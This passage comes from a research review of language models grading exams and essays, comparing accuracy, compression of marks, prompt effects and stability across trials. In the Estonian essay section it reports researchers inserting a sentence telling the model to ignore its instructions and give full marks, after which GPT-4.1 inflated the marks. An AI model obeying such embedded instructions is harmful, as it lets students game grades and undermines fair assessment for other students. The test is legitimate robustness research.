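*What a difference two years make* (Kortemeyer, 2026) compares three grading systems on the same exam and students to measure how much newer systems have improved. The 252 students took the handwritten thermodynamics exam at ETH Zurich in January 2024. In the system published in 2024, software converted the handwriting into text and described the diagrams in words, and GPT-4 marked the result. The 2025 system used GPT-4o for the conversion and GPT-4-Turbo for the marking. In the 2026 system, GPT-6 Astra read the scanned pages directly, together with a 25-page document of questions, solutions and criteria.

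The table gives R², the square of the correlation with the teaching assistants' marks.

| Part of the exam | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deriving a formula | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Drawing a diagram | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Numerical calculation | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Whole exam | 0.46 | 0.43–0.48 | 0.94 |

The diagram plots temperature against entropy for an aircraft engine, and its meaning depends on which states the lines connect and how they curve. If the description in words left out these details, the marking model could not recover them, which probably explains why the 2024 marks were unrelated to the assistants' marks.

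The criteria and the marking procedure changed along with the model, so the table measures the progress of whole systems. The exam and its solutions are also public, so GPT-6 Astra may have encountered them in training, although that would not reveal what a particular student wrote. But according to Schaus and Ronval, students took the UCLouvain exam too recently for either of the models they tested to have trained on it, and Gemini's correlations were still nearly as high as GPT-6 Astra's 0.97.

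GPT-6 Astra was still somewhat generous. Its totals were about 1.8 points higher than the assistants' on an exam worth 69.5, for both weak and strong students. On the numerical calculation, worth 5.5 points, the fitted line predicts a model mark of 1.1 for an answer the assistants marked zero and 5.4 for one they gave full marks. Errors in the assistants' marks may explain some of the difference, but nobody re-marked the scripts to check.

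The GPT-4 results from 2024 and 2025 are therefore out of date for handwritten problems. A new model might not do as well on the ventilation answers, where the criteria left out much of what the examiner was looking for.

### Strict and liberal marking

A small trial from July 2026 had much poorer results, although some of its models were from the same generation as those in the computing and Olympiad trials. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* covers seven questions from a discrete mathematics exam, with 28 scripts. The researchers first used a strict prompt that required explicit evidence and complete justification. It often denied credit for partly correct reasoning, so they added a liberal prompt that allowed credit for valid ideas despite imperfect notation or presentation, but told the model not to assume reasoning that the student hadn't shown.

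| Model | Average error on the total, strict | Average error on the total, liberal | Correlation, strict | Correlation, liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended | 12.7 | 8.0 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.5 | 8.2 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro Extended | 14.7 | 11.8 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 16.0 | 11.3 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
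| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.4 | 13.8 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The liberal prompt reduced every model's average error, but the errors remained large. The paper doesn't give the maximum mark, but its error figures imply that the best and worst scripts were only about 30 points apart. If the totals were roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation was about 7.5. Giving every student the class average would then give a root mean squared error of about 7.5, lower than the best model's 10.7.

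Most of the error seems to come from the model marking whole scripts too harshly or too generously. With the liberal prompt, ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking was wrong by an average of 1.87 points per question. If its errors on the seven questions had been independent and as often too high as too low, they would largely have cancelled, leaving an average error of about 5 points on the total. If all the errors on a script had gone in the same direction, the average would have been about 13 points, which is close to the actual figure of 11.3.

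Changing the prompt made little difference to how well most models ranked the students. Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.34, but with only 28 scripts the 95% intervals overlap (about 0.26 to 0.78 and −0.04 to 0.63), so the drop may be due to chance. The researchers wrote the liberal prompt after seeing how the strict one performed on this exam, and had no fresh scripts to test it on.

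The computing exams show that lenient marking isn't always more accurate. When Habibullah and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to be lenient, its average error on the computer vision exam fell from 4.69 to 2.69 points because it had been marking too harshly. On the machine learning exam, where it had not been harsh, the same instruction raised its error from 4.30 to 8.30. Similarly, an instruction to be strict improved none of the 17 open-weight models on the computer vision exam but improved seven on the machine learning exam, where most of them had been giving too many marks. These instructions mainly shift marks up or down, so before choosing one, course staff need to check against marked answers whether the grader is too harsh or too generous.

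Some strict instructions not only lower marks but can also make some models worse at distinguishing between students. The strict instruction in the computing trial included the sentence "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." With it, the error of 14 of the 17 open-weight models on the computer vision exam rose to at least 8 points out of 35, and three of them gave almost every student zero. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became harsher but still distinguished between students.

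### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | What the model received | Marks it was compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade and Yartsev | criteria written for specialists | one expert's | ICC 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Grévisse | reference answer or criteria | one teacher's | median difference 17% of the marks |
| *Automatic Short-Answer Grading in Sustainability Education* | criteria ordered by skill | raters' consensus | QWK 0.59 to 0.64 |
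| Habibullah and colleagues, computer vision | criteria, solution and guidelines | average of two examiners' | best average error 1.64 out of 35 |
| *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* | criteria, strict or liberal prompt | course graders' | correlation of totals 0.01 to 0.58 |
| Schaus and Ronval, Gemini | rewritten yes-or-no criteria | official, from teams of 4 to 7 | correlation of totals 0.92 to 0.97 |
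| Pathak and colleagues | solutions and detailed criteria | official, checked by a second examiner | correlation of totals 0.91 to 0.97 |
| Kortemeyer, 2026 | solutions and 95 criteria | teaching assistants' | correlation of totals 0.97 |

Of the factors a teacher can control, the content of the criteria probably matters most. Nagl concludes that analytic criteria written for the particular task improve agreement between automatic graders and humans more than anything else. The trials with high agreement had such criteria, including partial credit and accepted alternatives, and usually a worked solution. Lin's experiment with removing the official answer is consistent with this.

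The researchers also submitted answers to the models in different ways. The computing and UCLouvain trials used a separate request for each answer, and Kortemeyer's used one for each student. In the discrete mathematics trial, the researchers used the companies' commercial interfaces and files containing many scripts. Gemini sometimes failed to find the file, and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave unacceptable results until the researchers split the scripts into three batches. Its correlation of 0.01 may therefore reflect trouble with the files as much as poor judgement of proofs.

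Correlations, like the ICC, rise with the spread of ability in the class. In the UCLouvain trigonometry exam, the students' marks had a standard deviation of 4.77 out of 20, and Gemini's correlation was 0.92. In a class with half that spread, errors of the same size would reduce the correlation to about 0.77. Entrance exams attract candidates of very mixed ability, so an equally good grader would probably have a lower correlation in a final-year course.

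Totals usually agree better than marks on single questions, because some errors cancel. The ventilation marks were out of ten, while the UCLouvain totals covered several questions worth 20 to 50 points altogether. Kortemeyer notes that two markers can agree on a total while disagreeing about every criterion, if one credits two steps of a four-step solution and the other credits the remaining two.

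When a model is compared with only one examiner, that examiner's habits can look like the model's errors. The ventilation trial had only one expert, so its results can't separate the two. The sustainability and computing trials measured how far human markers differed, which makes their moderate and good results easier to interpret.

### What the models get wrong

Many of the models' grading errors involve partial credit. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, several models had almost no error on perfect handwritten solutions but much larger errors on imperfect ones. Models can give too little credit or too much. In the discrete mathematics trial, the strict prompt led models to withhold marks for incomplete but valid ideas. In the Olympiad trial, even with the revised instructions, GPT-5.5 gave some credit to about a fifth of the question parts with an official mark of zero.

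The model may also misread what the student wrote. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (Levine, Aenlle and colleagues, 2026) compared models with humans on each criterion separately and traced 87% of the best model's errors to misread handwriting. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* concludes that the main obstacle is reasoning about partial credit. These findings can both be true, because precise criteria leave the model less to judge, so misreadings make up a larger share of its errors. A teacher can catch a misreading more easily than an error in reasoning if the model's output includes a transcription of the student's answer.

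Some models give credit for the right words or formulas without checking whether the argument works. In the UCLouvain analysis exam, GLM 5.3 Flash's marks were too high by an average of 4.85 points out of 50. Its justifications showed that in long derivations with subtle mistakes, it tended to accept steps because the formulas looked familiar. Gemini 3.8 Flash checked the steps more reliably. Models may also give longer answers undue credit. In Grévisse's trial, GPT-4's marks correlated with answer length at 0.22, compared with 0.05 for the teachers' marks on the same answers.

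The opposite error is to reject a valid answer that doesn't look like the reference. Trigonometry problems often have several equivalent solutions, and Schaus and Ronval think this is why GLM's correlation on them was only 0.77. When a question asked for three examples and the key listed more, Gemini 1.0 Pro sometimes required the student to give them all. The teacher can prevent this by writing "any three of the following" in the criteria.

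Models used to make mistakes even when adding up marks. When the 2024 thermodynamics system prompted GPT-4 for 22 scores at once, the model often left some out or exceeded the maximum. The newer systems of Kortemeyer and of Schaus and Ronval avoid addition errors by calculating the total with ordinary code, but the model still has to check the student's own calculations. The numerical question had the lowest R² of the three parts Kortemeyer examined in 2026, but the study doesn't establish whether faulty arithmetic was the reason.

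None of the trials measured how often a model gives full marks to a fluent wrong answer, which would worry a teacher more than most of these errors. The closest figures are in Grévisse, where the teacher had deducted marks from 9% of the answers that got full marks from GPT-4 and 28% of those that got full marks from Gemini. Those answers may have been seriously wrong or just slightly incomplete. In the oddest case, a student asked for three causes of a heart condition had typed only the numbers 1 to 3, and Gemini's mark varied between zero and full marks over ten runs. Course staff can check for this problem by adding fluent but wrong answers, like the one about p-values, to the test and counting how many get full marks.

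## How closely models match examiners on essays

An essay gives a marker less to check against than a short answer does, because no key can list every point a good argument might make. Published results for essays also vary more widely. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. QWK ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 across the 38 studies for which it was recorded. Within one study, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, prompt and dataset.

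Agreement tended to be higher when the model had detailed criteria and example essays, and higher on standard public collections of essays than on ordinary classroom work. Li and colleagues call these descriptive tendencies and didn't calculate an average, because the studies used different measures and some reported only their best result. For a university, the bigger problem is that 55 of the 65 studies covered essays that test writing ability, often in a foreign language, and only seven covered essays that test knowledge of a subject. The most common models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which newer models have since replaced.

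### Psychology assignments from three universities

Corsi and colleagues tested newer models on 761 psychology assignments that staff at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham had marked for students' degrees. The Cambridge assignments were exam essays, averaging about 1,300 words. The others were coursework, mostly essays and research reports. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked each assignment on the British scale from 0 to 100, without seeing any marked examples.

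The researchers used 153 assignments to choose a prompt for each model and to estimate corrections, and used the other 608 only for testing. All three chosen prompts included how often each degree class occurred at the university, but none included its full marking criteria, which had not improved accuracy.

A British first starts at 70 marks, an upper second at 60, a lower second at 50 and a third at 40, and work under 40 fails. The table's best QWK is the highest that any model or combination of models reached. The other results are for a weighted average of the three models' marks. The last column shows the RMSE of an imaginary grader that gives every assignment the university's average mark.

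| University | Assignments tested | Best QWK | Average error | Same degree class | RMSE | RMSE of the imaginary grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 0.616 | 5.2 | 63% | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 0.420 | 5.2 | 53% | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Manchester Met | 364 | 0.345 | 8.3 | 35% | 10.5 | 11.2 |

Cambridge was the only university where the models did clearly better than the imaginary grader, which marks without reading the work. At Nottingham, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each had an RMSE of 7.6, which was worse than the imaginary grader's. At Manchester Met, 36% of the assignments were upper seconds, so giving every assignment an upper second would have matched the examiner's class about as often as the models did.

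The models detected some differences in quality, which the imaginary grader can't do. Their averaged marks had a rank correlation with the examiners' marks of 0.68 at Cambridge, 0.48 at Nottingham and 0.39 at Manchester Met. No model was best at all three universities. GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK of the three models at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two universities.

### Marks crowded towards the middle

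All three models gave marks that were closer together than the examiners' marks. Where examiners' marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by 2.5 to 3 points on average.

| Examiner's mark | Average difference, models minus examiner |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

The models would typically give about 64 to an essay that an examiner gave 75, which is a degree class lower. They would mark essays near the pass mark too high by about as much. These errors partly cancel out, so the average bias over all the assignments was only −2.5 points.

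The 2.5 to 3 points are the slope of the line that best predicts the model's mark from the examiner's, multiplied by ten:

slope = r × sd(m) / sd(h)

The slope can therefore be low because the models' marks have too little spread or because they correlate poorly with the examiners' marks. Both were true here. The standard deviation of the models' marks was 0.46 to 0.83 times that of the examiners' marks, depending on the model and university.

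Examiners' own errors also lower the slope. For a flawless grader, the slope would equal the examiner's reliability, var(T) / var(X). If that is 0.60, a flawless grader's marks would differ by an average of 6 points where the examiner's differ by 10. The reliability would have to be 0.27 for examiners' errors alone to shrink that difference to 2.7 points. Laming found correlations that low between examiners in one year, but the correlations in Laming's other year and on Dracup's compulsory psychology units were all at least 0.47. Examiners' errors therefore probably explain only part of the compression.

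### Why averaging the models didn't help

If three equally accurate markers make independent errors, averaging their marks divides the typical error by √3, or about 1.7. Averaging the three models' marks reduced the RMSE across all the universities only from about 9.6 to 9.3. At each university, the weighted average's QWK was statistically indistinguishable from the best single model's.

The models' errors were far from independent. All three erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% that Corsi and colleagues would expect from independent errors. The correlation between any two models' errors was 0.90 to 0.93, and averaging the models' marks removed only about 3% of the error, as expected at that level of correlation. The errors were not random variation, since each model gave nearly the same marks when it repeated the task.

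However, some of these shared errors may be the examiners'. If an examiner marks a good essay too low, three accurate models will all give it a higher mark and appear to make the same mistake. The researchers tried to allow for this by holding the examiner's mark constant when comparing the models' errors, and the correlations were still 0.74 to 0.78. But three flawless graders would also appear to share errors under this test, because they would agree with one another wherever the examiner was wrong. Determining whether the models or the examiner made the errors would require a second examiner's mark.

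Agreement between models is poor evidence that a mark matches the course's standard. The models agreed with one another most closely at Manchester Met, where they agreed least with the examiners. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a report from the project behind the study, gives a QWK above 0.74 for every pair of models, higher than any model reached with the examiners. Even so, all three chose the same degree class for only 56% of submissions. If a university used a second model to check the first, the two would therefore often agree on marks that its examiners would not have given.

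### What a correction can fix

The simplest correction adds the same number of points to every mark. Claude Opus 4.6 marked too harshly overall, so adding 3.9 points reduced its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 and raised its QWK from 0.39 to 0.46. This is a fair test of the correction because the researchers estimated the 3.9 points from the 153 assignments outside the test set.

To undo the compression, they also stretched the models' marks to match the spread of the examiners' marks. This raised Claude's QWK further, to 0.49, but its average error rose to 7.6, worse than with no correction.

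QWK and the average error can rise together because stretching also enlarges the model's mistakes. Suppose the examiner's marks have a standard deviation of 10 and the model's have 5, the averages are equal, and the correlation is 0.5. From the formulas in the section on agreement:

- before stretching, the mean of d² is 100 + 25 − 2 × 0.5 × 10 × 5 = 75, so the RMSE is 8.7 and QWK is 50 / 125 = 0.40;
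- after doubling the distance of every model mark from the average, the mean of d² is 100 + 100 − 2 × 0.5 × 10 × 10 = 100, so the RMSE is 10 and QWK is 100 / 200 = 0.50.

The correction doubles each mark's distance from the average, which leaves the correlation at 0.5. An excellent essay that the model had correctly placed 5 points above average moves to 10 above, closer to the examiner's mark, but one that it had wrongly placed 5 points below moves to 10 below, further from the examiner's mark. A course that judged the correction by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) alone would adopt it, even though it makes the typical mark less accurate.

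The researchers may have added to the compression by choosing the prompt with the lowest RMSE. When a grader's marks correlate only moderately with the examiner's, a narrow spread of marks gives a lower RMSE than a spread as wide as the examiner's. A different prompt might have compressed the marks less, but all the others they tried had a higher RMSE.

### Why the universities differed

The average error at Manchester Met was 3.1 points higher than at Cambridge. This could be partly because Manchester Met had more very good and very weak work, which the models mark least accurately. At Manchester Met, 64% of assignments had marks outside the 60s, compared with 47% at Cambridge.

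Corsi and colleagues calculated that the gap would shrink by only 0.4 points, or 12%, if the two universities had the same mix of degree classes. The remaining 88% came from larger errors on work of the same class. For example, the average error on assignments with marks in the 60s was 5.4 points at Manchester Met and 2.4 at Cambridge.

The study can't identify what caused these larger errors. Cambridge supplied only exam essays and the other two universities only coursework, so any effect of exam conditions can't be separated from the effect of the university. Among the types of coursework at Manchester Met, the average error varied only from 7.7 to 9.1 points, though the models under-marked research reports by 6.0 points and essays by only 1.4. The examiners at Manchester Met may also have been less consistent with one another, which would raise the measured error in the same way that less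 accurate models would.

The same three models with the same prompt designs matched the degree class on 63% of one psychology department's work and 35% of another's. For a university deciding whether to trust a grader, the size of this difference matters more than its cause, because a third department couldn't have predicted its own figure from either result.

### The Estonian school-leaving essays

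Karjus and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion. They used 1,545 essays from a trial of Estonia's digital school-leaving exams in spring 2024, about half from year 9 and half from year 12. Two assessors had marked each essay from 0 to 3 on each of nine criteria, for a maximum of 27 points. The models marked each criterion in a separate request.

| Model | Bias, year 9 | Average error, year 9 | Bias, year 12 | Average error, year 12 |
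|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.46 | 2.66 | – | – |
| o4-mini | 0.00 | 2.68 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | +1.71 | 2.94 | +4.68 | 4.97 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.11 | 2.95 | +1.73 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 | 4.24 | – | – |

In the researchers' own figures, the models' total scores fell within the range of human scores for only 46–68% of year 9 essays and 36–55% of year 12 essays. This contradicts their conclusion that the models always stayed within that range, even though they defined the range in a way that favours the models, as the section on examiners' marks explains. They also conclude that the models often matched the level of disagreement between human assessors, and on some criteria, such as vocabulary, the models' errors were close to the differences between assessors. Their other comparison, with the average of the two assessors, makes the models look worse than they are. The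 study therefore does not establish whether a model is as accurate as a third assessor.

The researchers also kept in the trial data some easy cases, in which students wrote only a few words or a poem and got zero.

The study also shows that accuracy on honest essays is not enough. The researchers added a sentence to each of 100 essays by Year 9 students, telling the model to ignore its instructions and give full marks. GPT-4.1 raised its marks by an average of 6.4 points out of 27, and every essay gained at least two points. The prompt had no protection against such orders, and a human marker would probably have noticed them.

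### Why the Estonian results look better

Much of the contrast comes from how the two studies measured success. In the Estonian study, the best models' average errors were about 10% of the scale in year 9 and 12% in year 12, compared with 5–8% in the British study. British examiners use only a narrow part of their 100-point scale, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they aren't evidence that the Estonian marks were more accurate. Karjus and colleagues compared the models' errors with human disagreement and didn't report QWK or correlation, so their results don't show how well the models separated strong essays from weak ones.

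The Estonian models also had a more reliable standard to match, because the researchers averaged two assessors' marks, while the British models had to match a single mark.

The examiners may have differed as well. Estonia has one national set of criteria, which its examination board has made clearer and more detailed since pilots with teachers and assessors began in 2023. The British marks came from staff on 50 modules at three universities. But the Estonian assessors didn't agree closely even with shared criteria. In the most extreme case, one gave an essay 19 points and the other gave it zero, though this may have been an error in the data. When human assessors disagree more, a model can more easily agree with them as closely as they agree with each other.

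The tasks were very different. An Estonian essay is about 200 words in year 9 and 400 in year 12, and five of the nine criteria concern language, spelling, punctuation and formatting. A psychology assignment is several times longer, and the examiner has to judge how well the student understands and criticises research. *Can AI grade your essays?* (2024), a study of German school essays, supports the idea that language is easier to mark. It reports that marks from OpenAI's o1 model correlated strongly with teachers' marks on language criteria, although o1 gave higher marks overall. In Estonia, however, a statistical program trained on assessors' marks did clearly better than the language models on punctuation and spelling.

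The Estonian study partly tests the effect of the task. The year 12 exam had the same nine-part structure as the year 9 exam but required longer essays, more sources and more abstract argument. The two models that marked both sets made larger errors on the year 12 essays and gave them too many marks. More demanding essays therefore probably explain some of the difference between the Estonian and British results, though no experiment has separated the effect of the task from the effects of the criteria and the examiners.

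### Bioscience and master's essays

Marking each criterion separately doesn't by itself prevent compression. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (2026), Kay, Rutherford and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words on seven criteria. Code then combined the seven marks into a total using the course's weights.

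The models hardly distinguished good essays from weak ones, although their average totals looked reasonable. An essay that an examiner gave 50 would get about 66 from the models, and one that an examiner gave 80 would get about 67. The examiners' average was 66.1, and the models' averages ranged from 3.6 points below that to 7.3 above, depending on the model and how the researchers presented the essays.

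Some of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the essays. They picked them by the examiner's mark to include as many high and low marks as possible, and an unusually high mark is more likely than an average one to contain an error in the student's favour. A second examiner would probably also have given those essays marks closer to the middle. But examiner error could not plausibly shrink a 30-point difference to one point.

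Kay and colleagues suspect that the criteria were partly to blame. Many university criteria separate the top levels only by words such as "good", "excellent" and "outstanding", which examiners learn to interpret through practice. They suggest describing concrete differences between the levels instead. This suggestion fits the better results on short answers with precise criteria, but they didn't test it.

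An average mark close to the examiners' can hide poor agreement on individual essays. In an Italian trial, *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025), five models were compared with examiners on 67 essays from a master's course in psychology, each proposing a project to improve well-being. DeepSeek Prover v2 gave an average of 26.8 out of 30, against the examiners' 26.3, but its marks for individual essays were almost unrelated to theirs. Agreement was low for all five models.

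This result is weaker evidence than it looks. The examiners' marks were bunched near the top, with a standard deviation of only 2.2 points, so even small errors would make the correlation low. The models' marks varied even less, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.8. Two people marked the essays, but the course kept no record of who gave which mark, so Gaggioli and colleagues couldn't calculate how well the examiners agreed.

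### What could change the conclusion

On present evidence, models match examiners much less closely on university essays than on short answers and problems with precise criteria. This conclusion might be wrong because the British study had no second marks, gave the models no marked examples, covered only one discipline, and used models from March 2026. Second marks or newer models could change the conclusion substantially. Marked examples might change it for some courses, but covering another discipline probably would not change it.

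Without second marks, nobody can tell whether the models did worse than another examiner would have. If two examiners' marks would have correlated at 0.47, the low end of Dracup's figures for compulsory units, the models did better than a second examiner at Cambridge, about as well at Nottingham and somewhat worse at Manchester Met. At 0.93, the high end, they did far worse at all three. Second marks on a random sample from each university would narrow this range. Whatever those marks showed, between 37% and 65% of assignments would have received a different degree class from the official one if the models' averaged marks had counted alone.

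Corsi and colleagues deliberately left out marked examples because they wanted to test the models as most staff would use them, and because results can depend heavily on which examples a prompt contains. Examples can show a model how strictly a department marks, but adding a constant to every mark already corrects much of the difference in strictness. The models had a greater need for help in telling strong work from average work, but in the bioscience study, supplying examiners' marks, alone or with feedback, brought only modest and inconsistent improvements. The models' marks were still more compressed than when they marked each essay separately with no examples. Examples that resemble the essay being marked might work better, as they did for the shorter answers that Yan and colleagues tested. Further training on a department's own marks might also help, but few courses have enough marked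 essays for it.

The bioscience results make it unlikely that compression is limited to psychology. Agreement could still be higher or lower in other subjects, and there is too little evidence on history, law or literature essays to say which. But a good result in another subject wouldn't show that the models work for essays in general, because these three departments differed so much within the same subject.

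Newer models are the hardest of the four to judge. None of these trials used a model released after March 2026, and Gemini 3 Flash was chosen over stronger Google models because the larger versions couldn't reliably handle so many assignments. On handwritten thermodynamics problems, Kortemeyer found a very large improvement between 2024 and 2026, but much of that probably came from reading handwriting and diagrams better, which wouldn't help with typed essays. In the bioscience study, GPT-5.1 Instant compressed the range of marks slightly more than the older GPT-4o did, but it is a fast model, and a newer one that reasons for longer might do better.

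The most direct test would be to run current models on the same 608 assignments. Only the original team can do that, because the students did not consent to any other use of their work. Other universities would have to test the models on their own essays.

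## Testing whether wording changes the mark

Two students who understand a topic equally well should get the same mark even if one writes stiffly and the other casually. The mark also shouldn't depend on how the teacher phrased the prompt or on which day the program ran. Comparing the model's marks with examiners' marks can't separate these influences, because students who write differently often also differ in what they know. The teacher has to change only the wording of the marking instructions in one test and only the wording of the student's answer in another, then rerun the program with nothing changed to see how much the marks vary by chance.

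Three figures describe the result of each comparison:

- the share of marks that changed;
- the average shift, which is the new mark minus the old one;
- the share of answers that crossed a grade boundary, such as the pass mark.

Suppose a model marks 200 answers, then marks them again after the teacher rewords the instructions without changing their meaning. Fifteen answers gain a mark and fifteen lose one. The average shift is zero, but 15% of the marks have changed. If ten of those answers crossed the pass mark, 5% of the students have a different result. If all thirty had gained a mark, the average shift would be +0.15, and the new wording would simply have made the marking more generous.

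If running the original prompt twice changes 4% of the marks, only about 11 of those 15 percentage points come from the new wording. The teacher can do this test without an examiner because it only compares the model's marks with each other. For the same reason, it can't show which of two marks is right.

### Variation between runs

A language model normally picks each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different marks. Many providers let users reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, although some variation can remain even at zero. Corsi and colleagues set the temperature to zero and had each model mark 165 of the psychology assignments five times.

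| Model | ICC between runs | Average standard deviation of an assignment's five marks | Same degree class on all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.999 | 0.01 | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.998 | 0.05 | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.968 | 0.73 | 86.7% |

GPT-5.4 put 22 of the 165 assignments in more than one degree class, even though its ICC of 0.968 was close to perfect. The small average standard deviation of 0.73 is also misleading, because all three universities allow only the marks 62, 65 and 68 in the 60s. That average can come from many marks that never change and a few that change by three points.

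In Lin's trial with exam questions, 73% of repeated marks were identical, and the typical variation was 5% of full marks. More reasoning made the marks steadier. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the variation fell from 8.0% of full marks at the lowest reasoning setting to 3.8% at the highest. In three of 288 gradings of the official answers, a model gave zero to an answer that it gave full marks in both other runs. Averaging three runs made no difference to Lin's overall results, but a second run would have revealed all three mistakes.

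As in the trial with patient summaries, stable marks were not always accurate. Gemini 3 Flash gave almost exactly the same marks every time and GPT-5.4 was the least stable of the three, but both had an average error of 7.2 points against the examiners. Removing all of GPT-5.4's variation between runs would reduce its RMSE of 9.6 by less than 0.05, since nearly all of its error recurs on every run. Marks can even be stable because they don't depend on the answers. Lin's models repeated their marks most closely on the six questions without published criteria, where they gave nearly every answer the same mark.

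### The wording of the instructions

Corsi and colleagues built 27 prompts by combining three choices, each with three options. Each prompt either left out marking criteria, gave a short description of each degree class, or gave the university's full criteria. It either left out the usual spread of marks, gave the share of work in each degree class, or gave those shares and warned that language models tend to crowd marks towards the middle. It asked the model either to give a mark directly, to judge each criterion first, or to choose the degree class first. Each model marked the 153 set-up assignments with all 27 prompts.

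| Model | Lowest RMSE | Highest RMSE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6 | 11.9 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.5 | 11.7 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8 | 9.5 | 0.7 |

Giving the models the full criteria helped none of them. It raised Gemini's average error by 1.3 points compared with no criteria, and changed Claude's and GPT-5.4's by less than 0.1. Giving them the shares of each degree class lowered the average error of Claude and Gemini by about half a point but did not help GPT-5.4. Warning them about crowded marks made no model more accurate and made Claude slightly less accurate.

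Each model had a different best prompt, and the best prompt also changed with the university. Gemini's best prompt overall came 18th of 27 at Cambridge, where the best one included the full criteria. But that ranking is based on only 27 Cambridge assignments, and Corsi and colleagues think that much of the difference between universities may be due to chance. Their main test supports this caution, because the three models' RMSEs with the chosen prompts ranged from 8.6 to 10.5 on the set-up assignments but only from 9.5 to 9.6 on the 608 test assignments. A teacher who picks the best of many prompts therefore has to measure its accuracy on answers that weren't used to choose it.

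Marks can change between prompts even when the average error barely does. Adding the shares of each degree class to the prompt left GPT-5.4's average error unchanged but lowered its marks by 0.9 points on average. The lower marks were closer to the examiner's for some students and further away for others. Corsi and colleagues have published every mark from all 27 prompts, so anyone can calculate how many assignments changed degree class.

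Their experiment varied the content of the instructions but gave each block of text one fixed wording, so it didn't test whether phrasing the same policy differently changes the mark. Habibullah and colleagues came closer to testing this. They kept two harsh sentences about withholding credit and changed only the adjective before them, from "strict" to "rigorous" to "fair". Across five models, this moved the average error on the computer vision exam by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 35, in no consistent direction.

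The two sentences affected the error far more than the adjective did. In three open-weight models, describing the assistant as harsh changed the error by less than two points, while adding both sentences raised it to between 20 and 26. In two of the runs that the researchers inspected by hand, 20% and 43% of the scripts marked zero had a justification that listed partial credit. A teacher can catch such failures by comparing each mark with its justification.

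To test phrasing directly, the teacher can ask two or three colleagues to write the same marking policy in their own words, then have the model mark the same answers with each version. If the marks differ, the policy may be ambiguous and need rewriting. But if examiners interpret all the versions the same way, the problem is with the model.

### Building pairs of answers

To test the wording of answers, the teacher takes an answer and changes one thing about it. For the physics question "Why does ice float on water?", the versions might look like this:

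| Change | Answer | The mark should |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water. | – |
| Other words | Ice stays on top because it weighs less than the same volume of water. | stay the same |
| One word makes it false | Ice floats because it is more dense than liquid water. | fall |
| Padding | Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water. Floating is an important topic in physics. | stay the same |
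| Added jargon | From a thermodynamic perspective, ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water. | stay the same |
| Spelling errors | Ice flotes becuase it is less dence than liquid watter. | stay the same |
| Second-language phrasing | The ice is floating because it has less density than the liquid water. | stay the same |

The last column applies to a course where answers are marked on content only. If a learning outcome covers academic writing, spelling errors may lower the mark, and the teacher has to decide by how much before running the test.

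The false version is essential because a grader that gives every answer two marks passes all the other tests. A grader that looks only for the words "ice", "dense" and "water" would also give the false version the same mark as the original. The most useful figure for the false versions is the share that keep their original mark, because each one is an error a student could benefit from. The fluent but wrong p-value answer tests for the same weakness.

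The original answers should come from the middle of the scale as well as the top, so that marks have room to rise when jargon is added or fall when spelling mistakes are introduced.

It is hard to change only one feature of an answer. In *Inside the Scorer* (2026), researchers asked a language model to add either grammar or spelling errors to essays and change nothing else. The grammar version turned "Three tours will be given" into "Three tour will be give". The spelling version misspelled words but also dropped capital letters at the start of sentences, so either change could explain a lower mark. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* reports a worse problem with automatic synonym replacement. Some replacements changed the meaning of the answer or broke its grammar, so the grading model was right to reject it.

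Software can produce the rewrites if somebody checks them. *perturber* (2026) describes a service that generates paraphrases, typing errors, simpler or harder versions and restatements with double negatives, and uses a second model to check that the meaning is unchanged. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of automated reviews of research papers, offers a careful method for testing second-language phrasing. The researchers rewrote papers in native and non-native styles and checked that the rewrites kept the content. Neither style contained grammatical errors, so a change in the review can't be a penalty for bad grammar.

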